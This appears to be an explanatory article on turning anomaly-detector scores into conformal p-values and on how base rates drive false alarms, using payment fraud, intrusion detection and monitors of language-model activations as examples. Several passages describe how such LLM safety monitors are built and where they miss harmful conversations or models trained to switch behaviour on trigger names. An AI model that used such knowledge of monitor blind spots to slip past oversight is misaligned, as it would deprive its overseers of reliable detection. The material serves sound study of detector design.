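# Conformal p-values and false-alarm budgets for anomaly detectors that screen millions of samples

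## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Anomaly detection is the search through a large body of data for items that did not come from the same process as the rest. Banks run it on card payments, network operators on traffic, and developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on conversations. An anomaly detector gives every item a score, and someone then has to decide how high a score warrants human review. Conformal p-values help with that decision by turning any detector's scores into false-alarm probabilities, and they require only a stock of normal examples. A false-alarm budget reflects the limit on how many alarms people can examine in a day. A system that screens millions of items can use up their time even if its error rate is low.

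A sample is whatever receives one score and can raise one alarm: a payment, say, or a conversation. A benign sample comes from normal behaviour, and an anomaly is a sample that does not. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call the two inliers and outliers. The number that the detector assigns is the anomaly score, and a higher score will always mean a more unusual sample. (Some software, including the isolation forest that Bates and colleagues used, has it the other way round.)

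### Learning from benign samples alone

An ordinary classifier learns to distinguish two classes, so it needs many examples of each. Anomalies are usually scarce, and a new one may look nothing like earlier ones. Many detectors therefore fit a model of normal behaviour to benign samples alone and score each new sample by how far it departs from that model.

One such score comes from inside a neural network. The network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer puts out a list of numbers, the activations, often several thousand of them. To build a detector, an engineer runs the network on benign samples, records the activations at one layer, and computes for each position j in the list a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, which is the usual spread around the mean. A new sample with activations h_j then gets the score

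s = √( Σ_j ((h_j − μ_j) / σ_j)² )

The formula measures each deviation in units of that activation's usual spread. If one activation normally varies by 2 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds about 0.06 to the sum for the first and 25 for the second. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to the change in activations from one layer to the next, on the grounds that misbehaviour shows most clearly in positions that barely change on clean inputs.

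The fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for how activations vary together. Two activations can each lie well within their normal range but form a pair that never occurs in benign data, which the simple formula can't detect. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones far better than plain distance did. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed it for whole conversations in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They used the activations of a model's last hidden layer and fitted the mean and joint spread on safe conversations only.

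A card payment can be recorded as a row of values such as the amount, the hour and the type of shop, and the isolation forest is a popular choice for such data. In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed measuring how easily a point can be separated from the others. The algorithm takes a small random batch of payments (256 is the usual default), picks a feature at random, and splits the batch in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every payment is alone. Among small daytime purchases, a purchase of 4,000 euros at four in the morning will usually be alone after a few splits. A supermarket bill takes many more because it has hundreds of near neighbours.

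One such series of cuts makes a tree, and the algorithm builds about a hundred of them on different batches. A new payment follows the cuts down every tree, and the average number it passes, h̄, goes into the formula that *SilIF* (2026) sets out for payment fraud:

s = 2^(−h̄ / c)

Here c is the average number of cuts expected in a tree of that size, about 10.2 for a batch of 256. A payment that needs c cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores 0.71. The score approaches 1 as the number of cuts approaches zero.

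### Why a raw score is not a probability

A score of 0.71 is a count of cuts that c and the power of 2 have rescaled to a convenient range, not a 71% chance of fraud. Other software rescales the count differently. The package behind *Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (2024) subtracts the payment's mean path from the longest path and divides by the difference between the longest and shortest paths. If the longest path is 14 cuts and the shortest 3, the same payment in the same trees scores 0.81 instead of 0.71.

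The activation distance is also easy to misread. For a benign sample, each squared term averages 1. In a layer with 4,096 activations, as in the LLM Llama-3-8B, the sum therefore averages 4,096 and a typical score is about 64. Someone who read that as "64 standard deviations from normal" would raise the alarm over an average sample. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100.

An anomaly detector's scores rank samples from the least to the most unusual. This ranking applies only within one detector, since scores from different algorithms are not comparable, as *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (2024) points out. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) repeats an earlier survey's remark that how to interpret a score statistically is "the central question" for any use of these methods.

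Turning a ranking of samples into decisions requires a threshold, the score above which a sample raises an alarm. Operators often plot the scores and set the threshold where the bulk of them seems to end. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) object in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that this gives no control over false alarms, and that the operator typically learns the false-alarm rate only once the system is running. Judging by eye is least reliable for busy systems, which need a threshold that benign samples very rarely exceed. A plot of 500 benign scores will very probably not contain a score that only one benign sample in 10,000 reaches, so a threshold set just above the highest plotted score could produce few false alarms or far too many.

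Another approach is to decide in advance what share of samples to flag. In isolation forest software, this share is a setting called the contamination factor. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) ran the method at five settings from 1% to 20% and reported them all, because the true share of anomalies in its app-store data was unknown. The purchasing study flagged the top 1% of transactions, up to 500. Such a rule keeps the workload predictable, but it flags the same share of samples whether a day has no anomalies or many.

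A third approach is to assume that the scores follow a standard distribution and set the threshold from its tail. However, the shape of the distribution depends on the detector, as *K⁴* (2025) describes for detectors that scan computer logs. Some produce scores that fall off roughly exponentially, while others produce a sharp edge near zero with a long right tail. For the isolation forest, there is also little theory to guide the choice. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method finds geometrically isolated points, but still described its statistical properties as "little understood".

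### Counting the errors

A detector with a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm on a benign sample (a false alarm, or false positive), or it can miss an anomaly. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 samples.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign samples | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Anomalies | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Four ratios from this table carry most of the later argument:

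- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that raise an alarm: 18 of 900, or 2%.
- The detection rate is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm: 72 of 100, or 72%. Other names for it are recall, power and true-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are anomalies: 72 of 90, or 80%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all samples that are anomalies: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

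The FPR and the detection rate are easy to confuse with precision because all three involve alarms, but they have different denominators. The FPR and the detection rate each describe one row of the table, while precision describes a column, which mixes the two rows and so depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Reviewers experience precision because they only open samples that raised an alarm.

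A higher threshold lowers the FPR and the detection rate together. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) shows how steep the exchange can be. The researchers ranked security events with an isolation forest and checked the ranking against events already known to be malicious. By passing on at most the top 2.5% of events they caught about 40% of the malicious ones. To catch all of them they had to pass on 20%. (These are shares of all events, benign and malicious together, so they are not quite false-positive rates.)

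A score that ranks samples badly makes a poor detector at any threshold. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two LLMs to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They then fitted detectors, most of them on correct answers only, and measured how often an answer from the faulty rule scored higher than a correct one, which would be 0.5 by chance. For one of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, the average was below 0.8 on every task outside arithmetic and close to 0.5 on many. The model had never properly learned the faulty rule on some of these tasks, so there was little to detect, but detection was also poor on two tasks where it had. A false-alarm guarantee can still hold for a detector like this, even though it finds few anomalies.

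### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Statisticians treat each sample as a small test. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the sample is benign: it comes from the same distribution as the benign reference samples. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how surprising the sample would be if the null hypothesis were true, with small values for great surprise. What makes it a valid p-value is one property. For a benign sample, and for every t between 0 and 1,

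P(p ≤ t) ≤ t

So a benign sample has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, and at most a 0.1% chance of 0.001 or less. Unlike the threshold practices above, raising an alarm whenever p ≤ α guarantees an FPR of at most α, for whatever cut-off α the operator chooses.

If the exact distribution of benign scores were known, a new sample's p-value would be the share of benign samples that score at least as high. Because that distribution is unknown, the conformal method estimates the share from a finite set of benign scores in a way that keeps the p-value valid.

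A p-value is the probability that a benign sample would score at least as high as the one observed. People can easily mistake it for the probability that the observed sample is benign, which also depends on how common anomalies are and how they tend to score. For example, some samples will get p-values of 0.01 or less even on a day with no anomalies, and all of them will be benign, whereas a sample with the same p-value would have no chance of being benign if every sample that day were an anomaly.

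The mistake gets into print. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019) presents a detector whose benign scores should follow a standard normal curve, and interprets a score above 1.96 as a probability of only 0.05 that the object comes from the same mechanism as the normal data. At best that figure is the chance that a normal object scores so high. (Even as a tail area it is off, since the upper tail beyond 1.96 holds 2.5%.)

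A large p-value does not clear a sample either. It shows only that this detector found nothing odd, and another detector might.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Everything so far concerns whether a sample is unusual. The people who pay for a detector usually want to find fraud, intrusion, or a model that deceives its user. These cases are unusual often enough to make detectors useful, but a cardholder's legitimate honeymoon purchases can look more unusual than a careful thief's.

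Feng and colleagues combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance and set the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations exceeded it. They then machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The combination flagged 98.4% of these, while the classifier alone flagged none. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance, the combination's rate fell to 7.6%.

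They count the Swahili alarms as false positives, which is fair from a safety team's point of view. By the definitions above, though, the first batch of alarms was correct, because the detector had learned from conversations without Swahili and these samples did not come from that distribution. The statistical methods control only alarms on samples from the benign distribution, not alarms on harmless novelties. The remedy for those is a broader set of benign examples, which worked here.

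At that threshold, the same combination also missed harmful conversations. It caught only 1.8% of those in which an assistant wrote insecure code, even though they were designed to be unlike anything in the training set.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an online service handles N = 1,000,000 sessions a day. Each session is one sample and covers everything a user does between signing in and signing out. Of the day's sessions, 10 are truly anomalous and the other 999,990 are benign, so the prevalence is 0.001%. A detector scores each session when it ends. The service's team can properly review B = 200 sessions a day, which is the review budget.

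The team does not know that there are 10 anomalies or which sessions they are, and some may prove harmless on inspection. The example is deliberately severe. The card-payment data that Bates and colleagues used contain 492 frauds and 284,315 genuine payments, so the prevalence of fraud is about 0.17%, well over a hundred times the prevalence of anomalies in this example.

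## The base rate: why most alarms are false

Suppose the team in the running example sets its threshold so that the detector has an FPR of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%. About 1,000 of the day's 999,990 benign sessions raise an alarm, as do 8 of the 10 anomalies. The team gets about 1,008 alarms, five times what it can review, and the precision is 8/1,008, or 0.8%.

With a much higher threshold, the FPR might be 1 in 100,000 and the detection rate 50%. The team then gets about 10 false alarms and 5 true ones a day. It can easily open all 15, a third of which are anomalies, but it misses 5 anomalies instead of 2.

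The detector is reasonably good even at the lower threshold, where an anomaly is 800 times as likely as a benign session to raise an alarm. Most alarms are still false because benign sessions outnumber anomalies by about 100,000 to 1.

### Bayes' theorem and the odds of a true alarm

The same count works for any detector. Let π stand for the prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the FPR. Among N samples there are πN anomalies, and DπN of them raise an alarm. There are (1 − π)N benign samples, and F(1 − π)N of those raise one too. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

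precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of an alarm given an anomaly into the chance of an anomaly given an alarm. Because N cancels, a service whose traffic doubles at the same prevalence keeps the same precision, though its reviewers get twice as many false alarms.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a precision of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives

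precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × D / F

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds that a sample is an anomaly before anyone looks at its score. The second is how many times more likely an anomaly is to raise an alarm than a benign sample is. In the running example, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 0.8/0.001 = 800 gives odds of about 1 to 125 that an alarm is a real anomaly, and multiplying by 0.5/0.00001 = 50,000 gives about 1 to 2.

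The invented detector in the earlier table of 1,000 samples had a precision of 80%, even though its FPR was 2%, twenty times higher than 0.1%. The prior odds that a sample was anomalous were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the FPR, 0.72/0.02 = 36, gives odds of 4 to 1 that an alarm was correct.

The odds form also implies that an alarm is more likely true than false only when D/F exceeds the odds against an anomaly. When anomalies are rare, this means the FPR has to be lower than approximately the detection rate times the prevalence. At 50% detection, the team in the running example would need an FPR below 5 in a million.

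### Axelsson's calculation

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its error rates alone and forget how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

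He then applied the theorem to computer break-ins. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, where the machines write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs, that each would affect ten records. Intrusions would therefore affect 20 of the 1,000,000 records, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, which is twice that of the running example.

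With perfect detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.66

Precision is 58% with a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same FPR. If the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect detection.

To calculate the daily number of alarms, Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each. Two of the events were intrusions. An FPR of 1 in 100,000 then produces one false alarm a day. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 produces 100, so at best 2 alarms in 102 are real. Grouping leaves the prevalence at 2 in 100,000 because it divides both counts by ten, but it reduces the number of false alarms. A detector that scored every record separately would raise about 1,000 a day at an FPR of 1 in 1,000.

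Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for individual network packets and found a much larger workload. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day receives about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raise false alarms, analysts face about 442,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the site would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation assumes that an analyst opens each flagged packet separately, though one file transfer can consist of thousands of packets. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller for whole sessions.

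Axelsson also assumed that the site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a small number of alarms, especially if about half are false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support the 50% figure, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These seemed to him to indicate that most operators would have lost faith in the alarm by that point. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the conference version, has the same arithmetic but omits the 50% figure from this assumption. The 2% therefore follows from his assumptions about the site, but his remark that at 2% "no one will care less when the alarm goes off" is a judgement. Researchers have since run experiments on the effect of false alarms in intrusion detection, including *A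 Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023).

The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Axelsson defines it as the FPR, but in the passage about the officer a "50% false alarm rate" means that half of the alarms are false. At an FPR of 50%, the detector would flag half a million records a day. Erbacher found that the security literature uses the term for the FPR, for the share of alarms that are false, and even for the share of attacks that a detector misses, so a published "false alarm rate" is hard to interpret without its formula.

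Axelsson compared his required FPR of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of detectors of the time. He found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors, and their FPRs were at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the requirement, including one that looked for known attack patterns. More than twenty years later, Erbacher judged that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had FPRs of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

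### Why better detection barely helps

The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so raising it for a detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can multiply the odds that an alarm is real by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. This is why perfect detection raised Axelsson's precision only from 58% to 66%. In the running example at an FPR of 0.1%, raising detection from 80% to 100% moves precision from 0.8% to 1.0%.

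The FPR has much more room to fall. If the detection rate stayed at 80% and the FPR fell to a tenth of its current value, the team would get 100 false alarms and 8 true ones, a precision of 7.4%. If the FPR fell to a hundredth, there would be only 10 false alarms, and precision would be 44%.

Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the detection rate, so only a better detector can lower the FPR alone. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) shows that at a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the FPR to the detection rate. Raising the threshold therefore improves precision whenever the FPR falls by a larger factor than the detection rate. Between the two thresholds of the running example, the FPR falls by a factor of 100 and the detection rate by 1.6, so the odds that an alarm is true improve about 62-fold.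 The paper opens with a company choosing between two intrusion detectors. One catches 10% more attacks than the other but raises 100 times as many false alarms, so the odds that one of its alarms is true are about 91 times worse.

Precision alone is a poor target, however. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that it reaches its maximum as the FPR goes to zero, even if the detection rate goes to zero too. A detector that raised only one alarm a year would have perfect precision if that alarm was correct. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object on related grounds to a fixed false-alarm requirement like Axelsson's, which leaves out the cost of a missed intrusion.

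Accuracy, the share of all samples that a detector classifies correctly, is an even worse measure. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector in the running example is right about 99.9% of sessions, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of them. The absence of an alarm is equally uninformative, because about 2 in a million sessions without an alarm are anomalies, compared with only 10 in a million of all sessions.

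Security researchers know about the base-rate fallacy, but some still commit it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the field's leading conferences for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* and found the fallacy in 10% of them. Of the 49 authors who answered their survey, 77% agreed that it occurs frequently in security papers. In their example, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% FPR raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones when there are 100 benign samples for every attack.

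### When the prevalence is a guess

All these results depend on the prevalence, and Axelsson called his own probabilities "subjective". The next table gives the precision at both thresholds of the running example if the true number of anomalies is 1 or 100 a day instead of 10.

| Anomalies a day | Precision at FPR 0.1%, detection 80% | Precision at FPR 1 in 100,000, detection 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 83% |
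| 10 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 4.8% |

For anomalies this rare, a tenfold error in the prevalence makes the odds that an alarm is true wrong by a factor of ten. Precision changes by nearly the same factor when it is low, and by less as it approaches 100%. At the lower threshold, this uncertainty hardly matters for the decision because the great majority of alarms are false in all three rows, but at the higher threshold, the prevalence determines whether most alarms are true or almost none are.

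Axelsson's general conclusion, that false alarms limit what an intrusion detector can achieve, also holds over a wider range of prevalences than his specific requirement of an FPR of 1 in 100,000. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000 with perfect detection, a prevalence ten times higher than he assumed would raise precision from 2% to 17%, so most alarms would still be false. At 1 in 100,000, precision would be 66% at his assumed prevalence, 95% at ten times that prevalence, and 17% at a tenth of it, so the FPR a detector needs depends heavily on how common intrusions are.

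A factor of ten is a reasonable allowance. Ulvila and Gaffney report that a large 1998 test of intrusion detectors, which used simulated traffic, had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. That is about three times Axelsson's prevalence. In live use, attackers can also change the prevalence by attacking more or less often, and Cárdenas and colleagues include this possibility in their evaluation.

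The definition of an anomaly can matter even more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts of a working security centre. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them came from true attacks, and another 27% came from failed attempts. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only true attacks count as anomalies and about 27% if failed attempts count too.

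The alarm count can't reliably show how many anomalies there are either. If the number of anomalies in the running example doubled, the lower threshold would produce 8 more alarms a day. But the number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from day to day by chance, even if benign sessions were independent and the FPR never changed.

It is also risky to carry over precision from a test with a different prevalence. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to measure the resulting error. Their detector searched for economic announcements by looking for sharp two-minute moves in the price of a stock-index future, and an official calendar showed which of its finds were real. They ran it on three sets of time windows:

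| Windows searched | Share with an announcement | Windows flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 central-bank meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| 200 first Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| 1,569 mid-month business days | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

Averaging the first two results gives an expected precision of 95.5% on the third. Bayes' theorem, with the detector's FPR of about 36%, predicts 17.7%. That FPR is very poor, but the central-bank test could not have revealed it because every window contained an announcement, so false alarms were impossible. These figures come from one detector on one price series, but the arithmetic behind the drop applies to any detector.

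In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) recommend measuring the detection rate on as many anomalies as it requires and the FPR on as many benign samples as it requires, then computing precision for a range of prevalences. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can still see how low it can be before the detector stops being useful. Their example detector, with 60% detection and an FPR of 0.1%, has a precision of 86% at a prevalence of 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%.

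This approach assumes that the detection rate will be the same in live use as in the test, but it may not be, since new anomalies can differ from those in the test. The measured detection rate and FPR also have sampling error. Brabec and colleagues proved that if each true rate is known to lie within 20% of its measured value, the possible precisions span at most 20 percentage points at any prevalence. Very low FPRs are hard to measure that precisely. When the true FPR is 1 in 100,000, a test on 100,000 independent benign samples produces one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests produce none.

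## The conformal p-value and why it is valid

With a conformal p-value, an operator chooses the FPR in advance instead of estimating it afterwards. The method ranks a new sample's score among the scores of benign samples that played no part in training the detector. It has four steps:

1. Divide the available benign samples at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the detector on the training set alone and leave it unchanged from then on.
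3. Score the n samples in the calibration set.
4. Score each new sample, count the calibration scores that are at least as high, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1)

A sample raises an alarm if p ≤ α. The first three steps happen only once, and the detector can be anything that gives each sample a number. The Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues also accepts a detector that is already in use and calibrates it with a fresh set of benign samples. Anomalies in the training set may make the detector worse, but the p-value stays valid as long as the calibration set is benign.

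### An example with 19 calibration scores

Suppose that a small calibration set of 19 sessions has these scores, in ascending order:

41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58, 59, 61, 63, 66, 68, 72, 79, 94

A new session scores 75. Two calibration scores, 79 and 94, are at least as high, so p = 3/20 = 0.15. A session that scores 60 has seven calibration scores above it and gets p = 8/20 = 0.40. A score of 97 is higher than all the calibration scores and gets p = 1/20 = 0.05. A score of 9,700 would also get 0.05, because the p-value depends only on the order of the scores.

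At a cut-off of α = 0.10, a session raises an alarm if its score is above 79, because at most one calibration score is then at least as high. In general, the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The operator can therefore compute one threshold instead of a p-value for every session. If the team in the running example calibrates on 99,999 benign sessions and chooses α = 0.1%, its threshold is the 100th highest calibration score. On average, about 1,000 of the day's 999,990 benign sessions will exceed it, although the rate for any one calibration set can be somewhat higher or lower.

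### The proof

The proof assumes that the calibration samples and a new benign sample are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. If an engineer draws 20 sessions at random without replacement from last month's log, the draws are dependent because no session can come up twice, but they are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely. A steady upward trend in the scores would break exchangeability, because the newest session would tend to score highest.

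The detector applies the same fixed function to every sample, so exchangeable samples have exchangeable scores. Adding the new score to the n calibration scores gives a list of n + 1 scores. If the new sample is benign, its score is equally likely to be any member of that list. In the example, someone who saw the 20 scores without labels would therefore have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the new one.

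The p-value is the number of scores in this list that are at least as high as the new one, including the new one itself, divided by n + 1. Now imagine computing the same ratio for every member of the list and marking those for which it is at most α. All the marked members score at least as high as the lowest marked member, so they all belong to its count. That count is at most α(n + 1), so there are at most α(n + 1) marked members, a share of at most α. A new benign sample is equally likely to be any member, and therefore

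P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

In the example with α = 0.10, only the two highest of the 20 scores get a mark, and a benign session has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of them.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives the same formula from a permutation test, which compares the data with every possible reordering. The p-value is the share of the (n + 1)! orderings in which the last sample scores at least as high as the new one. Each sample comes last in n! orderings, so this share equals the number of samples that score at least as high as the new one, counting the new one itself, divided by n + 1.

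This holds for any score distribution and any calibration set size. If no two scores are equal, the p-value of a benign sample is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The FPR is then exactly k/(n + 1), with k as above. It equals α when α(n + 1) is a whole number and is otherwise less than 1/(n + 1) below α.

### Why the formula adds one

The 1 in the numerator counts the new sample, which scores at least as high as itself, and the 1 in the denominator includes it in the total. Without them, the p-value would be the share of calibration scores at or above the new score. With 19 calibration sessions, 1 benign session in 20 would score above all of them and get a p-value of zero, so an operator who set α = 1% would have an FPR of 5%.

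A larger calibration set doesn't remove the problem if the cut-off is very low. Suppose the team in the running example calibrates on 999 sessions and wants an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Without the added 1s in the formula, any session that scores above all 999 gets a p-value of 0 and raises an alarm. On average, 1 benign session in 1,000 scores that high, so the team would get about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10. With the added 1s, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, so no session can raise an alarm at that cut-off, and the team learns that it needs more calibration data.

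The same correction applies to thresholds. With 20 calibration scores and a target FPR of 10%, the conformal threshold is the second-highest score, which a new benign sample exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. If an operator instead sets the threshold at the third-highest score, so that two of the 20 scores exceed it, the FPR is 3/21, or 14.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the share of calibration scores above the threshold must be at most α − (1 − α)/n, slightly less than α.

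### Ties

Some detectors, such as those whose score is a count, often produce tied scores. The formula includes ties when it counts calibration scores, which makes the p-value larger than if it counted only strictly higher scores. In the example, a session that scores 72 ties with one calibration session and gets p = 4/20 = 0.20 instead of 3/20 = 0.15.

The proof allows for ties, so the guarantee still holds when scores tie, but the FPR can then be well below α. A broken detector that gives every sample the same score would get p = 1 each time and never raise an alarm. If the formula counted only strictly higher scores, the same detector would get p = 1/(n + 1) each time, and with 19 calibration scores and α = 0.05 it would raise an alarm on every sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the FPR falls short of α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a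 calibration score.

Breaking ties at random removes the shortfall. Let G be the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one and E the number equal to it, and draw a fresh random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, for each new sample. Then compute

p = (G + U(1 + E)) / (n + 1)

For the session that scores 72, G = 2 and E = 1, so p lies between 0.10 and 0.20. For a benign sample, this p-value is exactly uniform, so the chance that p ≤ α is α. If the n + 1 scores are grouped by value, the new sample belongs to a given group of g scores with probability g/(n + 1), and the formula spreads its p-value evenly over an interval of the same length. The intervals for all the groups fill the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping, which makes the p-value uniform.

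Some methods for monitoring streams require exactly uniform p-values. For deciding which sessions to review, however, the random number is a drawback, because the same session can raise an alarm on one run and not on the next. The session that scored 97 would get a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.05, and a value of 0.001 would be due to the random number rather than anything in the session.

### Why the calibration set must be separate

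Suppose a detector scores each sample by its distance from the nearest training sample, and an engineer reuses the training set for calibration. Every calibration sample is then its own nearest neighbour and scores zero. Nearly every new benign session will score higher than the whole calibration set, so it will get the smallest possible p-value and raise an alarm.

Most detectors fail less severely, but in the same direction. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a model tends to fit its own training data too closely, so new samples score higher than training samples do, and a threshold based on training scores is too low. The proof requires that the new sample be equally likely to take any place in the list, which is no longer true.

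The calibration set can also influence the detector indirectly. The guarantee fails if someone calibrates two prediction models on the same data and keeps the one with the smaller errors on that data, as in one of the textbook's exercises. An engineer who tries activations from several layers of a language model and keeps the layer with the lowest calibration scores makes the same mistake. The engineer should use the training set or a third set of benign samples to make choices like this.

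The detector also has to score new samples with a function that stays fixed after training. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that five methods in a popular anomaly detection library (COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF) don't meet this condition. Conformal p-values computed from these methods' scores are therefore not guaranteed to be valid.

### A random detector with valid p-values

The guarantee limits false alarms regardless of how good the detector is. For example, a detector could ignore the session and output a random number between 0 and 1. A new benign session's score would still be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so its p-value would be valid, and at α = 0.1% the FPR would be 0.1%.

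However, an anomaly is also equally likely to take any rank, so the detection rate is 0.1% too. In the running example, this detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch about one anomaly every 100 days, although 10 occur each day. A session it flagged would be no more likely to be an anomaly than one picked at random. The detector with 80% detection at the same FPR has the same guarantee and catches 8 anomalies a day. A detector that gave anomalies the lowest scores would also have the guarantee, but it would catch none.

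An operator has to test a detector on anomalies, or on stand-ins for them, to find out how many it catches, no matter how much benign data is available.

The guarantee applies to benign samples as a whole, so some kinds of benign sample can have an FPR far above α. If 0.1% of benign sessions came from people who use unusual software, and the detector ranked all of those sessions as more anomalous than the rest, they could produce nearly all the false alarms at α = 0.1%. The overall FPR would stay within the guaranteed limit, but almost every session from this group would go to a reviewer.

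### Other numbers that look like probabilities

Classifiers often report a confidence between 0 and 1, usually computed with the softmax function. Softmax converts the raw output z_i for each class into exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In a model with two classes, raw outputs of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and outputs of 4 and 0 give 0.98. Doubling all the raw outputs would make the model look much more confident without changing the class it chooses for any sample. A confidence of 0.98 therefore doesn't guarantee an error rate of 2%. An operator can still use one minus the confidence as an anomaly score and compute conformal p-values from it. In the two-class model, doubling the outputs wouldn't change these p-values, because the samples would stay in the same order.

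A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the benign mean. People often convert it into a tail probability by assuming that benign scores follow a normal distribution. The 19 calibration scores have a mean of 58.6 and a standard deviation of 13.1, so a score of 97 has a z-score of 2.9. Under a normal distribution, its tail probability is about 0.002, far below the conformal p-value of 0.05. The 0.002 figure is roughly right if benign scores are normally distributed, but 19 scores aren't enough to establish that.

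The assumption matters most far out in the tail. If benign scores fall off exponentially, as those of some log detectors roughly do, a benign sample has a 0.25% chance of scoring at least five standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. With a threshold at that point, the team in the running example would expect a false alarm every three or four days but get about 2,500 a day. Hennhöfer and colleagues' package can also replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores. This option allows arbitrarily small p-values, but they state that it is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

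Reviewers would most like to know the posterior probability that a sample is an anomaly given its score. Benign samples alone aren't enough to estimate it, because it also depends on how common anomalies are and how they tend to score.

### Origins

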